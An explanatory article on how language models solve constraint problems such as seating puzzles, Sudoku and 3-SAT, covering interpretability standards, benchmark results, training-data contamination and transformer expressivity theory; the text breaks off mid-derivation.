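# How language models solve constraint problems they were not trained for, and what remains unexplained

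## Constraint problems, language models and what counts as an explanation

Solving a constraint problem means finding values that satisfy several conditions at once. Examples include school timetables, Sudoku grids, map colourings and seating plans. Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve such problems even though nobody built them to do so. Explaining what computation inside the model produces the right answers is much harder than counting them, and this difficulty extends well beyond puzzles. John Pavlus noted in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, while the scientific interpretation of what such systems do remains unsettled.

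Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Constraint satisfaction problems*, define a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain for each variable (the values it may take), and a set of constraints, each of which limits the values that some of the variables can take together. A total assignment gives every variable a value, and it is a solution if it meets every constraint. A problem may have many solutions or none, although published puzzles usually have exactly one.

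### A seating puzzle and three ways to solve it

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla take seats 1 to 3, numbered from left to right, one person to a seat. Ben sits immediately to the left of Carla, and Anna is not in seat 1. The variables are the three people, and each person's domain is {1, 2, 3}. The constraints are the two clues and the rule against sharing a seat. The only solution puts Ben in seat 1, Carla in seat 2 and Anna in seat 3.

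The crudest way to find it is enumeration: list every possible order and check each one against the clues. Three people allow six orders.

| Seats 1, 2, 3 | Ben immediately left of Carla? | Anna not in seat 1? | Anna not in seat 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | yes | no | yes |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | no | no | yes |
| Ben, Anna, Carla | no | yes | yes |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | yes | yes | no |
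| Carla, Anna, Ben | no | yes | yes |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | no | yes | no |

The last column is for a variant of the puzzle in which the clue about Anna reads "not in seat 3" instead of "not in seat 1", so the solution becomes Anna 1, Ben 2, Carla 3. Two prompts form a minimal pair if they differ in one detail that changes the correct answer, as these do.

Checking every possible arrangement soon becomes impractical as a puzzle grows. Ten people can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the number of arrangements grows even faster in zebra puzzles, which *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) uses alongside Sudoku. In a zebra puzzle, each person in a row has several attributes, such as a name, a house colour and a favourite drink, and the clues link them. For example, one clue places the orange-juice drinker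 directly left of the coffee drinker. Three people with three attributes each have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements, while six people with six attributes each have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷.

Constraint propagation avoids the list by ruling out values that the conditions forbid, step by step, without guessing. The clue about Anna leaves her seats 2 and 3. Ben needs Carla on his right, so he cannot have seat 3, and Carla needs Ben on her left, so she cannot have seat 1. That leaves {2, 3} for Anna, {1, 2} for Ben and {2, 3} for Carla. Comparing the people two at a time now rules out nothing more, because every remaining seat is compatible with some seat for each of the others. The next step is to consider all three together. Somebody must sit in seat 1, and only Ben still can, so Carla goes to seat 2 and Anna to seat 3.

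Backtracking search guesses a value, follows its consequences, and undoes the guess if it leads to a contradiction. In this puzzle, the search can start with Anna and try the lowest seat first. The clue forbids seat 1, so it tries seat 2. That would leave Ben and Carla in seats 1 and 3, where they could not be neighbours, so it undoes the guess and tries seat 3. Putting Ben in seat 1 and Carla in seat 2 then satisfies all the clues.

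The encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction* classes constraint tasks in general as NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known method solves all of them quickly as they grow. The usual kind of propagation is fast, since its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can stall before it reaches an answer, as the pairwise comparison did above. A systematic search does not stall in that way, but it may have to try a huge number of partial assignments. Practical solvers therefore tend to combine the two by propagating as far as they can, guessing, and propagating again. A solver that only propagates will match a full solver on easy puzzles but do worse on hard ones.

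All three methods return Ben 1, Carla 2, Anna 3, so the answer alone doesn't show which method produced it. The methods differ in their intermediate steps. Enumeration, going down the table, reaches the solution of the original puzzle at the fourth row and the solution of the variant at the first. Backtracking, run as above, undoes a guess in the original and none in the variant. Propagation follows much the same steps in both.

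A correct answer also doesn't show that any of the three took place. A crude rule can solve both halves of the minimal pair without checking any constraints. It puts the person named in the "not" clue at the end of the row farthest from the forbidden seat, then fills the other two seats in the order given by the other clue. The rule fails if the clue about Anna is replaced with "Carla is not in seat 3". The right answer is then Ben 1, Carla 2, Anna 3, but the rule puts Carla in seat 1, which leaves no seat on her left for Ben.

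Trained models do differ in this way. *How Do Language Models Track State* studied a related task, in which a model reads a series of rearrangements of some objects and must give their final order. The researchers worked out several algorithms a model might use and the trace each would leave in its internal activity. They observed two of them, according to MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*. One groups neighbouring steps and combines the groups in a tree. The other first determines whether the final arrangement is even or odd, which narrows the options, before doing the grouping. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, points out that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute in radically different ways, one robustly and the other by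 a brittle shortcut.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that developers start with random parameters and train the model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Developers usually then tune the model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. This produces a general-purpose model, whereas a purpose-trained model is usually small and learns only from examples of one problem, such as Sudoku.

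Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vectors and adds something to them. The running total at a position is the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the work of a single layer as two additions. With h for the vectors that enter the layer, and with some rescaling left out:

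h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus all the components' outputs. Researchers can therefore ask what a single component contributed.

The attention part of a layer consists of many attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far and copies in a weighted mixture of the information held at their positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so it cannot move information between positions. In the seating puzzle, the words "not in seat 1" come before the position where the answer begins, so only attention heads can bring their effect to that position, either directly or through positions in between.

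At the last position, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If the model writes nothing before its answer, it therefore has to compute that answer in a fixed number of layers. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model first produces intermediate text. Each token of that text adds another run through the layers, and later runs take the earlier text as input. If a model solves the seating puzzle by backtracking, the abandoned guess might appear in that text, only in the vectors, or partly in both.

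Anyone who has the model's parameters can read all of them and record every vector the model computes. But these numbers are not an explanation, and on their own they are of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### What "not trained for" can mean

The claim that a model solves problems it was not trained for can mean three different things, some easier to check than others.

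The weakest version of the claim that a model was not trained for a task is that its developers did not train it on that task alone. This is true of any general-purpose model, because its training also covers other tasks, such as translation and programming. Developers may still include thousands of constraint puzzles in the tuning data, and outsiders can count them only if the developers publish that data.

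A stronger claim is that the particular instances were absent from the data. Researchers can check this for an open model with published training data, and the claim sometimes turns out to be false. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examined Olmo 3, one such model, and ZebraLogic, a widely used test made of zebra puzzles. One of the model's tuning datasets held exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the test's tasks. For puzzles with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was 70% or more. The model's score rose from 18% to 28.4% during a tuning stage whose data held no duplicates, and then to 32.9% after the stage whose data did. The study attributes the earlier rise to better general reasoning and the later one, probably, to direct training on the test. The final score is still well below the share of puzzles in the tuning data, so having a puzzle in the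 data does not guarantee that the model can reproduce its solution.

No such search is possible for a closed model. Barez and colleagues add that developers find it increasingly hard to keep test items out of text gathered from the whole web, and that even one copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score. Outsiders can still generate new puzzles at random. Shah and colleagues relied on this for their own purpose-trained models, because so many zebra puzzles are possible that their training and test puzzles almost certainly do not overlap. The same argument works for a closed model if the puzzles are large. It fails for the seating puzzle, which has so few logically distinct versions that a puzzle with new names and furniture would still be logically the same as an old one.

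The strongest claim is that the whole family of problems was absent from the training data. For general-purpose models this is almost never plausible, because the web is full of Sudoku guides and logic puzzles with worked solutions. It is also very hard to verify, even with open data, because a family of problems has no fixed wording to search for. A discussion of a wedding seating plan, for example, can describe a constraint problem without calling it one. With a closed model, testers can at best invent unfamiliar rules and hope that nothing close to them was in the data. Researchers who want certainty train small models on data they control.

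A model's exposure to worked solutions affects what needs explaining. If it was trained on many, it may have learned something like propagation from them. It may also have memorized particular answers or picked up habits such as the opposite-end rule. Success on unseen instances makes memorization an unlikely explanation but leaves the other two possibilities open.

### What an explanation has to do

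An explanation of how a model solves a constraint problem should name the steps, locate them in the model, hold up under causal tests, and predict the model's errors on new cases. An account that does all four describes a mechanism in the full sense. Many published accounts do one or two of these and can still be useful.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a machine that processes information. The computational level gives the goal and the logic behind it, the algorithmic level gives the procedure, and the implementation level gives the physical realisation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks and observe that we know essentially everything about the implementation, which consists of matrix multiplications. For the seating puzzle we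 also know the goal, but not the procedure. "The model uses the clues" only restates the task, while "The model removes seat 1 from Anna's options, then seat 3 from Ben's" would begin to describe the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to run from input to output with no unexplained gaps, in enough detail that someone could write it out as a program.

That program also has to be the one the model runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. An account with no "where" could describe a different solver that gives the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that the stages of an explanation match the model's intermediate states as well as its outputs. For the seating puzzle, this would mean identifying the layers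 and token positions at which Ben's options shrink from three seats to two. Researchers often express the result as a circuit, a set of components and the flow of information between them. But circuits can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes findings in which the circuit for a single behaviour changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined it.

Written reasoning makes it harder to say where the steps of a solution happen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which produces probabilities for the next token, from the larger system that samples tokens and feeds them back in. When a model writes "Anna cannot be in seat 1, so try seat 2", the step is visible in the text, which is part of that larger system. Only a causal test can show whether the final answer depends on that sentence.

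Causal tests matter because a model can contain information that has no influence on its answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the model's internal activations, might recover Ben's remaining options from one layer even if later layers don't use that information. Researchers can test for influence with activation patching. For example, they might take activations from the prompt with "not in seat 3", insert them into a run on "not in seat 1", and check whether the model now puts Anna in seat 1. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if disabling it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when everything outside the circuit receives activations from a different, corrupted prompt. By their account, few circuits are sparse, necessary and sufficient, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. Necessity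 can be hard to test because other components sometimes take over the work of a part that researchers have switched off, which Quanta Magazine reports as "emergent self-repair".

A causal test can refute a proposed mechanism, but passing one is weaker evidence than it first appears, because different explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations exhaustively, and they found many circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also compared two different algorithms with the network's internal states, and both passed the causal test with a perfect score. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary research,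 where two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, although each looked valid by the usual standards. Whether larger networks allow as many rival explanations is an open question, since nobody can enumerate them there.

This is one reason to demand predictions as well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data already available when it was proposed from how well it fits data not yet seen, and they treat testable predictions as a condition of any scientific explanation. Barez and colleagues propose a direct measure, which is the success rate of people who predict the model's behavior on new inputs after seeing an explanation, minus the success rate of people who have not seen it. For constraint problems, the most informative predictions are about mistakes. Every sound method gives the same correct answer,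 so a correct answer fits every hypothesis about equally well, but different methods tend to make different mistakes. If a model follows the opposite-end rule, it will put Carla in seat 1 when the clue reads "Carla is not in seat 3". If it can only propagate, it should do well on puzzles that require no guessing and sharply worse on those that do. If it searches, it should fail more often as the number of abandoned guesses grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends the same kind of test, using families of prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms.

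## How well models solve constraint problems when they can write out their reasoning

Puzzles that simple propagation rules cannot finish can separate models that only apply such rules from models that do more. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of these puzzles, called Snowflake Sudoku, to test a small purpose-trained solver. Each puzzle has its own random layout of 24 to 60 cells, in which certain groups of cells must hold different digits from 1 to 6. Two elementary rules can fill many cells in puzzles of this kind: fill a cell if only one digit remains possible for it, and place a digit if only one cell in its group can still take it. The set contains only puzzles on which these two rules get stuck. A simple solver that applies them as far as possible and then guesses needs three guesses on the median puzzle.

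In October 2026 they gave three leading general-purpose models 50 of these puzzles and 50 from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of ordinary 9 × 9 Sudokus that need long chains of deduction. Each model could produce up to 100,000 tokens and take up to an hour per puzzle, rather than having to answer immediately.

| Model | Snowflake solved | Mean tokens | Sudoku-Extreme solved | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
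| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 3,797 | 54% | 50,794 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2,303 | 68% | 28,336 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 2,447 | 44% | 18,797 |

The Snowflake scores are too high for the models to be using only the two elementary rules. The models aren't necessarily guessing, though, because more advanced propagation can sometimes replace a guess. For example, if two cells in a group can each hold only 2 or 5, no other cell in that group can hold either digit.

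On Sudoku-Extreme, many failures produced no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 ran out of tokens on 14 puzzles, and technical errors at the provider ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Most of the wrong grids the models returned broke a row, column or box constraint, which a final check would have caught.

Six months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 had solved none of 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Davis and colleagues list a reasoning effort and a token limit only for the October run, so part of the improvement may come from different settings rather than better models. Other scores from the first half of 2026 are also low. GPT-5 had the highest score on SudokuBench's 9 × 9 puzzles in March, with 25.7%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) presented the grids as images,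 and GPT-5.5 solved 45 of 200, or 73 with feedback from a constraint solver on its attempts. Those scores reflect errors in reading the images as well as errors in reasoning.

Difficulty also varies widely between kinds of constraint problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), nearly all of the six models failed Sudoku at every level, but they did much better on graph colouring and on cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 logic puzzles, with five instances at each of four difficulty levels. On several puzzles, such as Tents and Keen, GPT-5 solved all 15 instances up to the "normal" level and none of the five hard ones.

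GPT-5 did not always write more on harder puzzles. On Keen, its output rose steadily from about 2,300 tokens on trivial puzzles to 40,000 on hard ones, as one would expect from a search that abandons more and more guesses. On Galaxies, it fell from about 21,000 tokens on easy puzzles to 5,400 on hard ones. On Solo, a version of Sudoku, GPT-5 wrote about 800 tokens on each of the five easy puzzles and solved none, but wrote about 18,000 on each of the five hard ones and solved four. Five puzzles per level is weak evidence, but it suggests that a low score can reflect a short attempt as well as a missing ability.

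### 3-SAT and its hardness peak

Labels such as "easy" and "hard" depend on who made the puzzles. Researchers who want a more principled scale often use 3-SAT, a problem in which every variable is either true or false. Each constraint, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A formula is a set of clauses, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values makes all of them true.

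The key quantity is the number of clauses per variable. A clause on three different variables forbids just one of their eight combinations, so a random assignment meets it with probability 7/8. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

satisfying assignments. For 10 variables, that makes about 71 solutions with 20 clauses, about 3 with 43 clauses and 0.02 with 80. In large random formulas the change is abrupt. Below about 4.27 clauses per variable almost all are satisfiable, and above it almost none are.

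The work a solver has to do also peaks near 4.27 clauses per variable. With far fewer clauses, most guesses can still lead to a solution, and with far more, a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near the peak, solutions are rare and contradictions appear late, so a backtracking solver has to follow many wrong guesses a long way before it can reject them.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used this peak to separate reasoning from statistical shortcuts. Far from the peak, a model can do well using cues such as the tendency of long formulas to be unsatisfiable, but such cues carry little information near it. The researchers tested five models on formulas with at most 10 variables, presenting some as lists of numbers and others as a menu problem, in which each diner must get at least one liked dish or be spared at least one disliked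 dish. In the menu version, accuracy at finding a solution dropped to about 10% in the hard region for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored higher in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. Its accuracy also stayed about the same whether a formula had many solutions or few, while the others did better when there were many, as partial guessing would produce.

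R1's written reasoning resembled a solver's. R1 picked variables, followed the consequences and went back when it met a contradiction, whereas GPT-4o chose greedily and never went back. R1's typical mistakes were stopping before it had explored every branch, overlooking a clause, and treating a value as fixed after withdrawing it. Hazra and colleagues concluded that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning. That conclusion rests partly on the written steps, which may not have produced the answer. The formulas were also tiny. 10 variables allow only 1,024 assignments, and at that size the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual.

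Models look weaker on larger formulas. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on random formulas with 75 variables. Most answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the clauses, so their accuracy was near-perfect at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to zero at 5. The models also had to report how many guesses they had made. These counts did not consistently peak near 4.27 clauses per variable, whereas a real solver's did. Only GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as clauses were added, but the decline came too late and was too gradual. The usual measures put DeepSeek's reasoning model in the same second tier as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, so they are a poor guide to reasoning.

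Zhang and colleagues therefore tested models on minimal pairs. Each pair consists of an unsatisfiable formula and a copy made satisfiable by a single edit, such as negating one variable in one clause. A model gets a pair right only if it judges both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gets 50% of the formulas right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of the pairs. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right when the formulas had 25 variables. With 50 variables it got 35%, and about four in five runs timed out.

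GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, where clauses have two variables and solvers need no deep search, than on 3-SAT. This may be because models fail at search, but formula length could also explain it, since 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable and so can be much shorter. The researchers also rewrote the 3-SAT problems as problems about graphs and about packing boxes. On over 80% of the rewritten problems, most models gave the same verdict as on the originals. The researchers interpret this as a sign of stable decision rules, though models that answered "yes" by habit would agree with themselves in the same way.

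### Difficulty for a solver and difficulty for a model

In the random formulas used in the 3-SAT tests, the number of clauses per variable affects the length of the text and the likely answer as well as the solver's workload. A model could therefore fail near 4.27 clauses per variable for reasons unrelated to search. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, looked for formulas that are similar on the surface but differ greatly in how much work they give a solver.

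Verma used Tseitin formulas. Each edge of a graph is a true-or-false variable, and each vertex requires either an odd or an even number of its edges to be true. Every edge touches two vertices, so adding up the number of true edges at each vertex counts each true edge twice and must give an even total. Verma set the requirements so that the total had to be odd, which makes every formula unsatisfiable. A person who notices this can prove any of them unsatisfiable in one line. Standard solvers instead combine clauses, and the number of steps they need depends on the shape of the graph. On a ladder, a solver can move from one end to the other, keeping track of a few edges at a time. On an expander, a graph in which every sizeable group of vertices has many edges leading out of it, the solver has to track many edges at once, and the shortest refutation it can find by combining clauses grows exponentially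 with the size of the graph.

Expander and ladder formulas are similar in size, and both have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three variables per clause. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into a median of 5,550 contradictions on expanders and 117 on ladders. If the same formulas are hard for models and solvers, models should do better on ladders. Verma tested three models on smaller formulas, with 12 to 30 variables. Llama 3.3 scored 20 percentage points higher on ladders than on expanders and Mistral Large 3 scored 17 points higher, but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower. The pooled difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance. Dense random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose but among the hardest for the models, which got 27%, 2% and 0% of them right.

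A dip near 4.27 is therefore weak evidence that a model searches, because something else that varies with density may cause the dip. The absence of a dip is equally weak evidence that the model doesn't reason, since it may use a method that has difficulty elsewhere. This objection doesn't undermine Hazra's contrast between R1 and the other models, because all five were given the same formulas, but it does undermine the interpretation of the dip as a sign of search.

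Verma's result is limited because the three models judged only 18% to 53% of the ladder and expander formulas correctly, and the two Llama models usually called unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. If a model has no working method of refutation, there is no reason to expect ladders to be easier for it. Verma also measured how much a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it wrote more on ladders than on expanders, even though a solver would be expected to do more work on expanders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, there was no clear difference. A sharper test would need a model that gets most of these formulas right.

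### Many instructions at once

Users also impose several conditions at once when they ask for a text. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or using no word longer than eight letters. A program checked whether the models followed each instruction. With eight instructions, the models followed 40.7% of them on average but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, following 79.8% of instructions overall and every instruction in 64.2% of tasks. The share of tasks in which it followed every instruction fell below half at seven instructions.

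The chance of meeting every instruction falls steeply as instructions are added, even if they don't interfere with one another. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it meets all of five constraints with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and all of ten with probability 0.35. Vasileva checked for independence by measuring how often models failed both instructions in each of 601 pairs. The average correlation was only +0.067, and the pairs that did fail together mostly depended on the same feature of the text, such as the number of sentences.

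A model that met each of eight instructions independently at the pooled rate of 40.7% would meet all eight about 0.08% of the time, far below the observed 5.7%. Averaging over unequal models can produce a gap like this even if the instructions don't interact. Suppose one model meets each instruction 90% of the time and another never meets any. Their pooled rate per instruction is 45%, so the same calculation gives 0.2% for all eight. The actual pooled rate is 21.5%, because the first model meets all eight 43% of the time. Models also differ in how much their failures cluster. Vasileva says this is why the gap between the two scores ranges from 2.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 34 for Llama 3.1 405B.

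So the joint score can collapse without any interaction between particular instructions. The success rate for a single instruction also falls, from about 71% when it is given alone to 40.7% when it is one of eight, which looks like a general effect of having more instructions to follow. Asking for a plan first made no difference, and self-correction or taking the best of five attempts delayed the collapse by only one or two instructions.

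This explanation fits writing tasks better than puzzles. Vasileva's generator discarded combinations of instructions that could not all be met, which made up about 98% of combinations of 12 instructions, and a writer can often meet one of the remaining instructions without disturbing another. In a puzzle, the constraints share variables. In the seating puzzle with Anna, Ben and Carla, two of the six orders put Ben immediately to the left of Carla, and four keep Anna out of seat 1. If these clues were independent, a random order would meet both 22% of the time, but only one order in six does. Any method for solving larger puzzles has to handle such dependencies.

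An average score can also hide failures on the constraints that matter most. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to set the generators and voltages of a power grid. All met 55–60% of the constraints, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned at length. On a small grid, one model met every generator limit and 98.7% of the voltage limits, but only 7.5% of the power-balance equations, which tie the values together. It could have gotten most of its score by writing plausible numbers within the stated ranges.

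### Changes of wording and puzzles made of letters

Renaming the variables in a problem doesn't change its answer, so it is an easy way to test whether a model works on the logical structure. Verma did this with pigeonhole formulas, which encode the problem of giving n + 1 pigeons a hole each when there are only n holes. Llama 3.3 answered all five standard versions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 6.7% after Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the clauses, probably because it had recognised the textbook form. Llama 4's accuracy barely changed, but it had already got the standard versions wrong.

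In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 11 classic problems into MiniZinc, a language for constraint solvers. This tests whether a model understands a problem, not whether it can solve it. Claude 4 captured all 11 in their original wording. When the researchers put a new story around the same structure, the best models captured 8, and when they also added a misleading sentence, none captured more than 5. For Sudoku, they replaced the digits with chess queens in different garments, which caused no errors. When they then added a request to "maximise" the number of garments, the models treated the puzzle as an optimisation problem. A reader who took that request literally would do the same, so the change of story alone is better evidence. When car production became knapsack production, all three models misread how many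 items of each type the factory had to make, a mistake none had made with cars.

Models can also miss many valid answers in letter puzzles. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on 58 New York Times Spelling Bee puzzles. (This is Rakesh Verma, not the author of the solver study.) The player gets seven letters and must list words of at least four letters that use only those seven and always include one particular letter. The F1 score combines precision, the share of listed words that are valid, with recall, the share of valid words listed. GPT-5-mini scored 0.761, and Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models, scored 0.343. Their precision was similar, at 89% and 80%, but GPT-5-mini found 68% of the valid words and Qwen3-32B found only 23%.

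Written reasoning helped mainly by removing invalid words. For the smallest Qwen model, it raised precision by 45 percentage points and recall by 8. This pattern suggests that a model generates likely words and then checks them against the rules. The words that models missed also suggest this. Between 86% and 95% of human players found "data", "poop" and "loll", while the models missed them between 89% and 96% of the time. A procedure that went through the letter combinations in order would find "data" as easily as any other four-letter word. Tuck and Verma suggest that the models favour words with typical spelling patterns. Tokens may also contribute, because a model receives most words in pieces longer than a letter.

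### Contamination and training on puzzles

ZebraLogic puzzles turned up in the tuning data of Olmo 3, and there is indirect evidence that test problems also leaked into the training data of models whose data are secret. Pellegrino and Mauro gave the three models they tested the first half of ten well-known problem descriptions. The models completed between four and six of them closely enough to suggest that the text was in their training data. The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and at least one match may be a coincidence.

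As another check, *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collects 23,777 puzzles written by people and compares scores on puzzles posted before and after a model's training data ends. On its sample of 255 puzzles, the standard error is between 4 and 8 percentage points in each period, so only a gap of roughly 15 points or more would clearly stand out from chance. The sample can also mislead in other ways, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 65.5% on it but 54.5% on 197 puzzles from the full collection.

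A model may benefit from practice on the same kind of problem even when the test puzzles are new and random. Constraint puzzles suit reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, because a program can generate them without limit and grade them instantly. According to Verma, the SATQuest tool generates satisfiability problems and checks the answers for both training and testing. Hazra and colleagues tentatively credit reinforcement learning for R1's lead over DeepSeek V3, the base model it was built from. Such training doesn't always help much. Bernier and colleagues rewarded models for each constraint they met and saw modest gains on some grids, but on the smallest grid the share of power-balance equations satisfied fell from 7.5% to 6.25%.

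Puzzle training of this kind makes it even harder to claim that a current model was not trained for such tasks. The rise in Sudoku-Extreme scores between April and October could be due to better general reasoning, practice on Sudoku, or more room to write out reasoning.

### Which hypotheses the scores exclude

The models' behaviour rules out some explanations of how they solve these problems. They cannot have solved Snowflake puzzles by recalling stored solutions, because Davis and colleagues generated the layouts at random. GPT-5 got 79% of the minimal pairs right at 25 variables. The two formulas in a pair are almost identical, so it cannot have done this by favouring one answer or judging a formula by its length. Mistakes also rule out a complete, error-free search, at least for R1, which failed on formulas with 1,024 possible assignments, and for the October 2026 models, which returned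 Sudoku grids that broke the rules.

Several quite different methods could produce high scores on small puzzles and lower scores on large ones. A model might guess and backtrack but occasionally lose track, as R1's text suggests. It might use advanced propagation rules that make most guesses unnecessary, or rely on habits learned from thousands of similar puzzles that fail once the wording changes. It might also switch between these methods from puzzle to puzzle. Researchers need to see the intermediate steps to tell these possibilities apart. When Hazra and colleagues chose R1, its developers showed the full reasoning text, while the companies behind most other leading models hid theirs or displayed it only on a website.

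## How much a model can work out before it writes anything

Researchers can test how much a model depends on its written steps by making it answer without them. The model then has to do all its computation in its layers. Theorists have worked out a good deal about what a fixed number of layers can compute.

### What layers can do and what written steps add

A transformer does a lot of arithmetic for each token, but most of it happens in parallel. A calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be. Writing out the reasoning allows a longer chain, because each token carries a result from one run of the model into the next. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), writing T intermediate tokens raises the possible number of serial steps from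 the number of layers to about T.

This limit affects some ways of solving constraint problems more than others. In the seating puzzle with Anna, Ben and Carla, a model could test all six orders in parallel and keep the one that satisfies every constraint. That takes few layers, but with more people the number of tests soon becomes unmanageable. Backtracking requires holding far less information at once but takes many more sequential steps, because each guess depends on how the last one turned out.

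*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, places transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision in the complexity class TC⁰ or below. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if their gates can count how many inputs are true. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph is probably outside TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve this problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, but a fixed number is not enough unless some widely held conjectures are false.

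*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) examines the same question for written tokens. If the number of tokens grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, a transformer still cannot find paths in a directed graph, again assuming standard conjectures. A few extra layers can therefore do more than equally few written tokens. An extra layer updates the vectors at every position, whereas an extra token passes on only one word or piece of a word. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

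These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit. For puzzles up to a given size, a shallow network could in principle store every answer in a table, so the theorems don't predict the size at which a particular model will fail.

### A transformer that searches by writing

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can solve 3-SAT if it writes out its steps. The transformer in the proof has seven layers with five attention heads each, and it imitates DPLL, a classic backtracking algorithm named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. After each guess, DPLL looks for clauses in which every term but one has become false. The remaining term must be true, which may settle further clauses.

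The construction turns each clause into a list of zeros and ones, with a place for every variable followed by a place for every negated variable. With three variables, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). A second list marks every term that can still be true. If x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ has no value yet, this list is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying the two lists place by place and adding the results gives

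1×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 1.

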